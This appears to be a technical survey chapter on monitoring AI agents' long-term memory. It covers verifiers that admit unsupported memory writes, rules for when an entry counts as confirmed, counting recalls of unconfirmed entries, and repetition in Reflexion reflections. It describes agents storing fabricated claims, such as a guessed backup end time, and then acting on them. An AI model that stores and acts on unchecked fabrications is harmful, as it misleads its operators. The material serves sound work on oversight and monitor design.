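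The monitor should treat the agent's earlier replies the same way as its memory entries. They are evidence of what the agent said, such as a promise to a user, but not of facts such as when a backup ends. If an older entry's parent links lead to a job log, the monitor can still follow them and check the new entry against the log.

### Checking the whole meaning of an entry

Even when the monitor has found the right passages, the entry may claim more than they do. Liu and Zhao divide each entry into semantic obligations, which are all the claims, relations and qualifications that the evidence has to support. Their example is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The evidence must show that the user moved to Boston, that the user took the new job and that the job caused the move. With O(m) for the obligations of memory m and E for the evidence, the rule is

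m is supported ⇔ E supports o, for every o in O(m)

A conversation that mentions the move in one place and the job in another meets two of these requirements, but it doesn't show that the user moved because of the job. An agent that stored the sentence anyway might later assume that the user will leave Boston if the job ends.

Checking each fact separately can miss unsupported relations. In a test on 512 constructed records, Qwen3-30B-A3B detected 60.8 per cent of these relations when it judged the whole memory, but only 16.5 per cent when it judged each factual claim separately. For Gemma-4-31B, the detection rate fell from 93.7 per cent to zero. Storing one claim per entry makes provenance easier to track, but the builder also has to require evidence for causes, dates and degrees of certainty.

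Liu and Zhao then tested whether verifiers could keep unsupported memories out. Of the 400 writes, 391 had a settled label, with 313 supported by the wider history and 78 not supported. Three open-weight models decided whether to admit each one, first with the cited passages, then with the wider history, and finally with both the wider history and a list of the entry's obligations.

| Verifier | Evidence and method | Unsupported writes admitted | Supported writes admitted | Writes rescued by wider history admitted |
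|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| | Wider history, obligations listed | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| | Wider history, obligations listed | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
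| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| | Wider history, obligations listed | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The verifiers admitted between 59.0 and 89.7 per cent of unsupported writes. A monitor that raised an alert for each rejection would have detected between 10 and 41 per cent of them, with a false-alarm rate between 3 and 16 per cent. More history helped all three models keep sound writes whose citations were incomplete. It did not reliably help them reject unsupported writes, and Gemma and Llama admitted more of these with the wider history than with the citations alone. Listing the obligations lowered Gemma's admission rate for unsupported writes to 59.0 per cent but barely changed Llama's. Qwen's improvement from 84.6 to 76.9 per cent could be due to chance, since it is based on only 78 writes (p = 0.24).

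*ConMem* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a different system. On a balanced sample of 400 HaluMem memories, that system's gate kept 93.5 per cent of the valid ones and rejected only 38.5 per cent of the distractors.

### Scattered evidence and extra checks

To find out why unsupported memories are accepted, Liu and Zhao built 70 families of examples. Each family contained a valid and an invalid memory, with the relevant evidence either close together or scattered across several passages. When the evidence was scattered, the Qwen verifier detected only 8.6 per cent of the invalid memories when it judged each memory as a whole, and 11.4 per cent when the memory's obligations were listed. Valid memories often need evidence from several places, but several plausible pieces of evidence also make an unsupported combination harder to reject. The researchers call this the distributed-evidence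 paradox.

The backup agent could combine a message stating that the backup began at 23:40 with another stating that maintenance finished at 02:00, and record that the backup finished at 02:00. The entry uses words and figures from both messages, but neither establishes it. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, the Qwen verifier's acceptance of invalid memories fell from 65–88 per cent, depending on the method, to 0–10 per cent, so the length of the evidence doesn't seem to be the problem. The verifier usually rejects invalid memories when evidence is missing, but often accepts them when related evidence is present and nothing links the pieces.

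More detailed checking can create false alarms. The researchers kept supported memories and their evidence the same but asked the verifiers to check additional statements independently known to be true. Gemma admitted 93.3 per cent of these memories with no additional statements, 12.1 per cent with two and 2.6 per cent with four. Llama's rate fell from 97.4 to 35.5 per cent with four. Qwen's fell only from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent, although its underlying support score fell for almost every memory.

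Liu and Zhao attribute the decline to noise that builds up as a verifier checks more content. But the additional statements came from other memories of the same conversation, and the verifier was still given the same passages, which may not have covered all of them. Some of the rejections may therefore have been reasonable. Under either explanation, the list of obligations should contain only what the entry itself asserts, and a builder should test any change to the list on entries already known to be sound.

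These results all come from conversations, so they may not carry over to an operations agent whose evidence is job logs and command output. The study includes few memories that the history directly contradicts. The three verifiers are open-weight models, and a stronger model might reject more of the unsupported writes. The choice of threshold also matters, since Qwen admitted 96 to 99 per cent of unsupported writes without tuning.

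Rejecting every doubtful write would also do damage. In a small controlled test, Liu and Zhao gave a model a correct memory, a distorted one or none. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions affected by the distortion, and having no memory raised it by 92.8 to 99.5 points on questions that depended on the memory. With verifiers this unreliable, it is safer to mark an entry that fails the check as unconfirmed than to delete it, and an entry that passes should not count as confirmed without a closer look at the evidence.

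## Deciding what counts as confirmation

A monitor that counts recalls of unconfirmed entries needs a rule for when an entry becomes confirmed. If the rule is too loose, the agent's own summaries can confirm a fabrication and reset its recall count. A rule that is too strict leaves accurate entries permanently unconfirmed, so they keep raising alerts.

| Candidate | Independent of the entry? | Should it confirm the entry? |
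|---|---|---|
| Fresh tool result | Yes, if the tool read something the agent did not write | Yes, if the result bears on the claim |
| Source document | Yes, if it does not derive from the entry | Yes, while the document is current |
| Explicit statement by the user | Yes, if the user did not learn it from the agent | Yes, on matters the user is in a position to know |
| The user's silence | Barely related to the truth of the claim | No |
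| Agreement among samples of one model | No | No |
| Agreement by a second model | Partly | No |
| Other entries that say the same | Only if they have observations of their own | No, though those observations may |

### Five copies and five observations

Suppose that, before any evidence, there is a 20 per cent chance that the backup ends at 02:00, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a certain kind of source reports 02:00 with probability 0.8 if that is the real end time and 0.2 if it is not. One report from such a source has a likelihood ratio of 4 and brings the odds to 1 to 1. Five reports with independent errors multiply the original odds by 4 five times, bringing them to 256 to 1. A copy of an earlier report, like entry 2, still has a ratio of 1.

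| Five entries that all give 02:00 | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that 02:00 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of a fabrication | 1 | 20% |
| Five copies of one observation | 4 | 50% |
| Five independent observations | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 99.6% |

Much real evidence lies between the last two rows. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact weights for a simple case in which each report is right 65 per cent of the time and the errors of reports from one source are correlated. Starting from even odds, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0 (a probability of 86.5 per cent), 1.70 at 0.3 (74.1 per cent), 1.27 at 0.6 (68.8 per cent) and 1 at full correlation (65.0 per cent). Counting each source once discards some real evidence unless the reports are exact copies. That loss is acceptable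 in a monitor because it only keeps an entry unconfirmed a little longer.

The runtime should do this counting, rather than the model following an instruction in its prompt. When Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol complied in all 744 cases where the errors were uncorrelated, but their answers moved further from the exact probability. GPT-6 Luna complied in only 165 of those cases, yet its answers improved.

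### Testing for independence in the log

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a formal test for whether two items count as separate evidence. Let R(u) be the accepted source records, such as signed user messages or sensor logs, from which item u ultimately derives. Items u and v are independent when

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

A fabrication has no sources, so it cannot be a second source for anything. To confirm an entry, a monitor needs a slightly different test, because the entry may have no source. The confirming evidence must have at least one source record and must not derive from the entry. If the agent copied an entry from a log line, rereading that line passes this test. It shows that the copy is accurate but adds no second observation of the backup.

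Both tests depend on what the log contains. If two runbooks (written operating instructions) repeat an email that the log doesn't include, they look independent. He and Yu checked their rules on 24 hand-written cases, and the rules blocked all 19 unsupported statements and passed all five supported ones. A simpler rule based on source labels let 18 of the 19 through. The check used no language model or retrieval system, so it shows only that the rules work as designed on tidy inputs.

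### Tool results and documents

The best confirmation of entry 1 is the backup job's own log, but other tool results can look just as good. A command that prints a runbook just repeats entry 1 if the agent wrote that page from entry 1. A status command that reports "success" is independent of the entry but doesn't give an end time. The confirmation record should quote the part of the result that bears on the claim, and the runtime should check who last wrote the source that the tool read.

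Running the same tool again is good evidence that the first reading was not a passing glitch, but a server with a wrong clock will give the same wrong time on every run. Documents are also limited as confirmation because they often describe what should happen. A runbook that requires the backup to finish by 02:00 supports an entry about the schedule, but the entry in the example is about when the backup actually ends.

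### What the user says and leaves unsaid

After the incident with the false claim about Claude Mythos, the developer ישראל חן proposed a ranking of confirmations in *Agent memory v2*. User confirmation ranks highest, followed by primary sources, tool results and agreement by a second model. A model's confidence can be used to choose which entry to check next, but never to confirm one. The design had not been built when the post appeared.

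This ranking works for preferences and permissions, where the user is the authority. For the backup, it puts a manager's memory above the job log, which seems wrong. A builder could instead set a separate ranking for each kind of claim.

A user can also repeat the agent's own claim back to it. If the agent's weekly report gives 02:00 as the time the backup ends, and the user later writes that it ends at two, the message looks like a new source. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) uses "data incest" for the same problem among people who rate things, where someone's earlier rating influences the ratings of others and then returns to that person as if it were independent information. The runtime can search its log to see whether it has already shown the user the same value and, if it has, have the agent ask how the user knows.

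A confirmation should count as explicit only if the user asserted the claim itself. A user who replies "yes, go ahead" to a proposed restart has approved the restart, but may not have thought about when the backup ends. A question such as "can you restart it once the backup finishes at two?" doesn't confirm the end time either, because the user only assumes it.

Silence is weaker still. Let d be the probability that the user would object to a false statement, and assume that the user never objects to a true one. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

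P(silence | true) / P(silence | false) = 1 / (1 − d)

If the user would catch one false statement in ten, the ratio is 1.11, which raises the 20 per cent in the backup example to 21.7 per cent. Repeated silence from the same person adds less than this formula suggests, because a user who doesn't know when the backup ends will miss the error every time. The assistant's unconfirmed false statements in HaluMem are errors of this kind, and memory systems stored many of them. Silence should not count as confirmation even if the agent has asked the user to correct any errors, because the user may not have read the message.

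### Agreement among samples of one model

Asking a model the same question several times evens out random variation in its answers but adds no new observation. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consistent errors, which a model gives as its default answer and repeats in all 15 random samples. They used trivia and science questions and scored each error detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. Among the 2024 Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many consistent ones.

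Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, use repeated sampling to decide whether to admit a new entry. Given a candidate entry m and a context c, the model rates K times, from 0 to 1, how strongly c supports m. The gate admits the entry if

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ τ

where s₁ to s_K are the ratings, and Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Since the ratings concern support in the context, this is a grounding check with an averaged score. It can reject a fabrication that the model would repeat every time, provided that the context contains only real observations and the model notices that the claim is missing from them.

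If the model misjudges the claim the same way each time, averaging preserves the mistake. Zhang and Li acknowledge that the verifier may keep accepting plausible but wrong claims when there is too little context to judge them. Extra samples also made little difference in their tests on short synthetic texts. Going from one sample to ten lowered the share of admitted entries that were false from 6.89 to 5.57 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B, and left it at 0.20 per cent with Llama-3.3-70B. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 had a larger effect, cutting Qwen's share from 6.89 to 1.19 per cent.

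Real conversations were much harder for the gate. Zhang and Li took facts from two collections of conversations and altered one detail in each fact to make a false counterpart. On LoCoMo-Contam, the published rates for Qwen imply that the gate admitted 15 of 50 false statements and rejected 21 of 50 true ones. On MSC-Contam, it admitted 22 of 41 false statements and rejected 3 of 41 true ones.

In the conversation tests, the gate also had an advantage that it would lack in a deployed agent. It took its context from the agent's memory, where Zhang and Li had already put the correct version of every fact. For the backup agent, the same search would return entry 1, and entry 2 would probably score close to 1 in all five samples. None of the experiments tests whether the gate rejects a restatement of a fabrication already in memory. Using the gate on a new entry is therefore reasonable with the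 original documents or tool output as context, but a pass should not count as confirmation.

### Agreement by a second model

A second model that has not read the job log knows no more than the first about when this company's backup ends. However different its training, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1. On questions of general knowledge its agreement is worth something, but less than a second independent opinion, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts n models with a mean error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

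n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three papers apply it to models that act as judges. The judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) chose the better of two responses. Those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) decided how one sentence relates to another, and those in *SynthAVE* (2026) validated labels for online shopping.

| Source | Judges | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
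|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models from different providers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Unanimous agreement is weaker confirmation when judges' errors are correlated. On Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges were right on 90.9 per cent of the items they all agreed on, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so using better models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and a majority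 vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent. The formats may explain much of the difference. Two judges who both pick the wrong one of two responses must pick the same one, whereas two models can get a trivia question wrong in many different ways. Tan and colleagues also used a stricter standard, counting an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. Their result is a reason to ask the second model an open question without showing it the entry. If its answer disagrees with the entry, that would be a good reason to look for evidence, but the entry should stay unconfirmed even if the answer agrees.

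A second model can also judge whether a job log supports the entry. In that case, the log is the evidence, and the model only reads it.

### Other entries that say the same

Memory entries that agree with a claim are the least useful confirmation of it, and an agent that can write to its own memory produces many of them. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared three histories that began with the same old claim. In the first, the memory system stored the claim once. In the second, it also retrieved the claim six times, and in the third, it wrote a derived entry after each retrieval. Across 190 questions and four memory systems, retrieval alone left the claim's share of the search results essentially unchanged. Writing derived entries increased that share sharply, and the extra entries later crowded out a verified correction. The claim kept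 its advantage through 30 more searches after the writing stopped.

Li and colleagues group entries into families by ancestry and admit at most one entry per family to the context. Summaries of the same retrieval belong to one family even if their wording differs, while independent sources that agree stay in separate families. Their full method, which also keeps superseded entries out of the answer, raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2 to 91.6 per cent with Kimi K2.6. The experiment supplied the parent links and a correct replacement for each old claim. A monitor can use the same grouping without changing what the model reads. It should trace agreeing entries back to the observations behind them and treat any new observation as a candidate confirmation.

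### GovMem and the limits of automatic promotion

A June 2026 preprint tests several of these rules together in GovMem, a policy for deciding whether a claim that recurs in agents' records should become a reusable memory. Before counting observations as support, GovMem accounts for reasons they might agree even if the claim is false, such as a shared source, agent, prompt or tool. It then searches for counterevidence, limits the claim to the setting where it applies, and promotes it, rejects it or sends it to a person.

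A breakdown of 83 candidates shows how the type of dependence affects the outcome. The third and fourth columns give the share of wrong promotions under two simpler rules, one that counts repetitions and one that considers a claim's source and scope.

| Relation between the observations | Candidates | Wrong, counting repetitions | Wrong, source and scope | GovMem promoted | GovMem sent to review |
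|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46 | 15.2% | 4.9% | 16 | 25 |
| Shared tool | 8 | 50.0% | 42.9% | 3 | 5 |
| Same agent repeating itself | 7 | 71.4% | 66.7% | 2 | 4 |
| Copied source | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Shared prompt | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| Low-trust source | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 8 |
| Unknown | 7 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 7 |

None of GovMem's 21 promotions in this breakdown was wrong. It sent every candidate with an unknown relation to review. That is a sensible default for a monitor too, because missing links are not evidence of independence.

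In synthetic tests, GovMem reduced the share of false promotions from 0.597 to 0.040 and still promoted 96 per cent of the claims that deserved it. By the preprint's own account, these tests suit the signals the method looks for. On 120 human-labelled candidates from the project's own records, the share of false promotions was 0.371 with the source-and-scope rule and 0.032 with GovMem. However, the review burden was 0.692, and GovMem directly promoted only 44.8 per cent of the deserving candidates.

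On the 35 held-out cases, the false-promotion share was 0.111. The held-out and overall rates are consistent with a single false promotion, which would be one of nine in the held-out set and one of 31 overall. With one error in nine, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to 48 per cent, so the test can't show whether GovMem does worse on new material. GovMem also didn't clearly beat the simpler policy of sending all correlated candidates to review.

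The results on outside material were far worse. Reviewers examined 133 candidates from the records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and judged none safe to promote automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. The dependency-aware rule had promoted 72 of the candidates, and 11 had passed a separate verification gate. Reviewers rejected all 11 because the supposed verification was usually standard test output, a warning, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging. The researchers had picked the 133 candidates because they looked suspicious or consequential, so the result is little evidence of how common bad promotions are. But it does show that a monitor can trace a claim to a real tool result that doesn't support it.

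### When a confirmation should expire

A confirmation shows only that an entry was correct when someone checked it. If an administrator then moves the backup to 03:00, a backup time that the agent confirmed against last month's log is now wrong, though its record still shows it as confirmed. A search won't filter it out because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, a stale memory can remain highly relevant to the query.

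ישראל חן's design returns an entry to unverified status when a higher-ranking source contradicts it. It has no separate expired state, because every part of the system that reads entries would have to handle it. This design depends on a contradiction turning up, but an agent that relies on its memory may never look for one. The model's own judgement is not a dependable substitute, since the benchmark *STALE* (2026) found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the update.

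A monitor therefore needs a time limit as well, which it can calculate from the date of the confirmation without adding a state. If facts of a certain kind change at an average rate of λ per day, the probability that one still holds after t days is e^(−λt). To keep that probability above q, the confirmation should last no longer than

t = −ln(q) / λ

If backup times change twice a year on average and the builder wants 95 per cent confidence that nothing has changed, a confirmation should last about nine days. An operator can estimate the rate of change, λ, from the change history of each kind of setting. Some events, such as an edit to the entry, a change to the backup's configuration or an observation that contradicts the entry, should end a confirmation at once. When an entry's confirmation lapses, the confirmation of any entry that depended on it should lapse too.

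An entry about a dated event, such as "the backup on 3 March ended at 02:00", needs no time limit because later changes can't make it false. It can stay in memory after the general claim "the backup ends at 02:00" has become unconfirmed again. If the agent records what it read with the date, only the inference about tonight's backup needs a fresh check.

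## Counting repeated recall of unconfirmed entries

By the time the backup agent schedules its restart, it has recalled entry 1 six times, and nobody has compared the end time with the job log. Each recall gives a monitor another chance to catch a fabrication that passed the checks at write time. The unconfirmed-recall count is the number of times an agent has recalled an entry since it was last confirmed, or since it was written if it has never been confirmed.

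The runtime can keep the count with three rules.

```
on write(entry):
    if entry replaces an older version:
        count[entry] = count[older version]
    else:
        count[entry] = 0

on recall(entry):
    if entry has no valid confirmation:
        count[entry] = count[entry] + 1

on confirmation(entry, result):
    if result is "supported":
        count[entry] = 0
```

A new version of an entry keeps the old count, so rewording the entry doesn't reset the count. A confirmation is valid if it covers the current version, has not expired and rests on evidence independent of the entry. Recalls made while a confirmation is valid don't add to the count, since the agent was relying on a checked entry. A check that is inconclusive or contradicts the entry leaves the count unchanged, but a contradiction should raise an alert whatever the count is.

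### Variants of the count

The rules above count every recall the same way. Three variants count recalls differently, and all three can be calculated from the log of the backup example.

| What the monitor counts | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recall | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct tasks with a recall | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalls that the agent used | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Every recall, plus recalls of derived entries | 8 | 1 | 1 |

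Here, counting distinct tasks gives the same total as the raw count because the agent loaded entry 1 once per task. If task 4 had crashed and reloaded the notes three times, the raw count would be 9, although only six tasks relied on the entry.

Counting only the recalls that the agent used, rather than every entry a search returned, leaves tasks 3, 5 and 6, in which it wrote the two summaries and scheduled the restart. But the runtime can't detect that the agent used an entry until the model has produced its output. When the notes load for task 6, the count of used recalls is still 2, while the raw count is already 6. The raw count is therefore better for holding up an action, and the count of used recalls is better for a later review.

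The last variant adds the recalls of entries 2 and 3 to those of entry 1, because both summaries repeat its claim. It counts task 6 three times, since the agent loaded all three entries in that task. A monitor can avoid this by combining the two ideas. Let T(e) be the set of tasks that recalled entry e while it was unconfirmed. The number of tasks exposed to the claim is then

F(e) = | T(e) ∪ ⋃ T(d) |, taken over all unconfirmed entries d derived from e

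For entry 1, F is 6. If the agent then recalled only the two summaries, both in each of ten more tasks, the raw count of entry 1 would stay at 6 and each summary's count would reach 11, but F would reach 16. If consolidation replaces several entries with one, the new entry's task set should be the union of theirs.

The monitor should count recalls of a derived entry towards a parent only if the runtime copied text from that parent or the derived entry cites it. Including parents that are only possible would inflate F, because every recall of a summary would count towards everything that was in the context when the agent wrote it. Storing sets of task ids rather than a single number lets a builder switch between variants without collecting new data.

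### Why popular entries look suspicious

A high count means that a lot of work has relied on an unchecked entry, but the entry may still be true. If an agent runs 1,000 tasks a day and loads 20 of its 5,000 stored entries for each one, it recalls the average entry four times a day. A fixed limit of five recalls would flag that entry on its second day. In practice, a few useful entries, such as the user's time zone, would probably account for most recalls and raise most of the alerts. If the runtime loads a whole notes file before each task, every line in the file gets the same count.

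Under some conditions, the count does say something about truth. Suppose that each time the agent recalls a true entry, there is a probability c that it comes across evidence for the entry and the runtime records a confirmation. Suppose also that a false entry never gets a confirmation and that the agent overlooks any evidence against it. After n recalls without a confirmation, the odds that the entry is false have risen by a factor of

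1 / (1 − c)ⁿ

If c is 0.1, six recalls give a factor of 1.88, which raises the chance that the entry is false from 5 per cent to 9 per cent. If c is zero, the factor stays at 1 regardless of the number of recalls. The backup example is close to this case because the agent has no reason to open the job log.

How often an entry is needed and how likely it is to be confirmed both depend on its type, so a monitor should compare each entry with others of the same type and age. Suppose entry 1 is three weeks old and has 6 unconfirmed recalls, while an entry of the same age giving the user's time zone has 400. The time zone's count is ordinary if the median for profile facts of that age is 380, but entry 1's count is unusually high if operational settings of that age have a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 4. Percentiles suit this comparison better than averages because a few frequently recalled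 entries can distort an average.

The share of comparable entries that have been confirmed also matters. If nine in ten settings with at least six recalls have been confirmed, entry 1 is an exception worth investigating. If hardly any have, the operator's problem is that the agent rarely checks its settings.

Comparing entries won't reveal the fabrications if the consolidation step makes up a time for every maintenance note, because all those notes will have similar histories and none will stand out. The monitor therefore also needs an absolute limit, at least for entries that can trigger a serious action. Setting that limit means weighing false alarms against missed fabrications.

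In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) combine the frequency of recall with a measure of usefulness. They delete redundant records according to how often the agent has recently retrieved them, and delete poor records according to how well tasks went when the agent used them as examples. Their experiments also suggest that recall matters most when a new task closely resembles a stored one, because the agent's output then tended to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. An agent that answered questions about health records got 13.0 per cent right when it stored everything it did, 16.9 per cent with a fixed memory and 38.9 per cent when it stored only correct work. Xiong and colleagues selected the correct work by comparing each output with a known answer, which an operator seldom has. But when a task has a measurable outcome, such as a failed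 job, the runtime can attach that outcome to the entries the agent used.

### Products that reward frequent recall

OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on the user's own computer, uses recall counts in the opposite way, to help decide which short-term notes a background process promotes to a long-term memory file. According to its *Dreaming* documentation, a note needs at least three recalls, three distinct queries and a score of 0.75 by default. The score gives a weight of 0.30 to relevance, 0.24 to frequency, 0.15 each to query diversity and recency, 0.10 to recurrence over several days and 0.06 to the richness of the note's concepts. Confirmation is not among these signals. Entry 1 would meet the recall requirement by task 3, and would also meet the query requirement if the agent searched for something different in each task.

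OpenClaw's command reference describes a provenance filter, which excludes notes marked as untrusted or as system text before the rest are ranked. But when OpenClaw imports old sessions, it accepts lines from the owner and the agent and rejects tool output. This is a sensible defence against an attacker's web page, but it is counterproductive when the error is the agent's own, because the agent's guess about the backup would be eligible and the job log would not.

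OpenClaw counts every entry that a memory search returns, whether or not the agent uses it. The counts also include searches that a person runs from the command line, so an administrator who doubts the 02:00 entry and searches for it could bring it closer to promotion. A builder who reuses these counts for a monitor would first have to filter out these manual searches.

### Repeated reflections in the Reflexion logs

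*Honest Lying* comes closest to testing a monitor that looks for repetition. It reanalysed public logs of Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The agent used gpt-3.5-turbo and attempted tasks in 134 ALFWorld environments, with up to 15 trials each. It received the correct task description at the start of every trial, but at the end it learned only whether it had passed or failed.

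The study's measure is the Reflection Repetition Rate, or RRR. For an environment with reflections M = {r₀, …, rₙ},

RRR = |{rᵢ : i ≥ 1 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / (|M| − 1)

The similarity function, sim, is Python's SequenceMatcher, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two texts. RRR ranges from 0, when no reflection closely copies an earlier one, to 1, when every reflection after the first does. In the study, an environment counts as frozen if its RRR is at least 0.5.

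Fifty environments needed at least one reflection, and 16 of them (32 per cent) were frozen. The agent wrote 121 reflections in those 16, and none named the task's object. In one environment, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent was shown the right instructions each time.

Frozen environments took 7.6 trials on average to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the rank correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.808. Part of this correlation is built into the measure. An agent that solves a task after one failure has written only one reflection, which can't repeat anything, so the formula divides by zero. With an average of 1.5 trials, roughly half or more of the unfrozen environments must have been in this position. An agent that keeps failing writes more reflections, and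 each new one has more earlier ones to match. The researchers also warn that frozen environments may have been harder.

The study also compared ALFWorld with three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Feedback | Reported as frozen | Reported average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 | 0.64 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 | 0.83 |
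| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 | 0.059 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | Failing unit tests | 4 of 23 | 0.59 |

The researchers conclude that vague feedback produces frozen memories because the agent has to guess what went wrong. This is plausible, but the comparison across benchmarks is weak evidence for it. The HotpotQA row can't be right as it stands. If 46 of 100 questions had an RRR of at least 0.5, the average over all 100 would be at least 0.23, but the reported average is 0.059. In the paper's text, the researchers describe the 46 as questions the agent never answered correctly and 0.059 as the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer. They also treat the ALFWorld and WebShop averages as correction rates, although a high RRR is supposed to be a bad sign.

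### What removing the memory changed

To test whether the reflections caused the failures, the researchers reran the 16 frozen environments, wiping the agent's memory before each trial. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, compared with seven and eight trials when it kept its memory. It did not solve the other 14 within the ten-trial limit. If alerts are meant to find harmful memories, this experiment supports only 2 of the 16, a precision of 12.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 38).

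Even this result is uncertain because the paper's figures for the original runs are inconsistent. Its table lists 2 to 14 trials to solve each of the 16 environments, with 12 of them solved in fewer than ten. Yet the total solved in the same table is zero, and according to the text, none finished within ten trials. If the individual numbers are right, the agent solved 12 environments within ten trials with its memory and only two without it. The memory would then have helped more often than it hurt, even though the reflections named the wrong objects. The reruns may also have used a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo from the one in the logs.

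Erasing a single belief is a more precise test than erasing everything, which can mix the effects of losing false beliefs and useful techniques. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that build towers in a simulated world and keep their own memory files. One agent's file contained the false belief that placing blocks would not stack them reliably and that the agent should throw them instead. When the researchers removed every mention of this belief, the agent's score for its tallest tower rose significantly. When they removed a useful technique from another agent's file, its tower-building got worse.

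*Honest Lying* also tried to prevent false reflections. A program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to the model, so the model no longer had to work out what had failed. With this help, 134 of 156 reflections named the right object, average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 environments. The new prompt also restated the task, so the model may have copied some of the correct names from there.

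### The repetition rate as an alarm

RRR detects an agent that keeps writing the same text, whereas the unconfirmed-recall count detects an agent that keeps reading the same entry. In Reflexion the two happen together, because the agent writes another reflection after each failure and reads earlier ones before the next trial. In the backup example, RRR would probably be 0 while the count for entry 1 is 6, because the two summaries repeat the 02:00 in different words and among other material. If the agent had written only entry 1 and read it a hundred times, RRR would be undefined.

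Character matching is also a poor guide to meaning. "The nightly backup ends at 02:00" and "the nightly backup ends at 03:00" score about 0.97 and would count as near-copies, although they contradict each other. "Backups are finished by 2 a.m." means the same as the first sentence but would score far below 0.85.

The more serious problem is that true statements can also be repetitive. When the researchers repeated the experiment with gpt-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object. Average RRR was still 0.53, so an alarm set at 0.5 would have gone off in at least some environments. The reflections may have been wrong in other ways, since the model solved only two of the 16 environments. In one, it issued the headings of its own plan as actions for nine trials in a row.

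The programming problems show the same weakness. When the researchers told the model which unit test had failed on the four frozen HumanEval problems, average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent now solved two of them immediately, without writing any reflections. On the other two, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00, but all 18 reflections mentioned the actual error, so the agent was repeating an accurate diagnosis.

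The study doesn't provide enough data to calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because the researchers checked the named objects only in frozen environments. Reflections in the other 34 environments may also have contained false claims. The researchers calculated RRR on finished runs, so they don't report how early it would have triggered an alarm. If RRR were calculated during a run, it would fluctuate sharply at first, because with two reflections it can only be 0 or 1.

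Gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o-mini are also several generations behind current systems, and the Qwen3-Coder-Next agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* solved more than 90 per cent of their ALFWorld tasks. A newer model might misread its instructions less often or repeat itself for different reasons.

Even so, RRR takes little compute and may be a useful sign that an agent has stopped learning from its failures. The study's own test is better for finding false reflections. The task description named the object, so a monitor that compared each reflection with the description would have flagged all 121 false ones, starting with the first in each environment, and none of gpt-4o-mini's 142 reflections.

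### Screening recalled entries before the model answers

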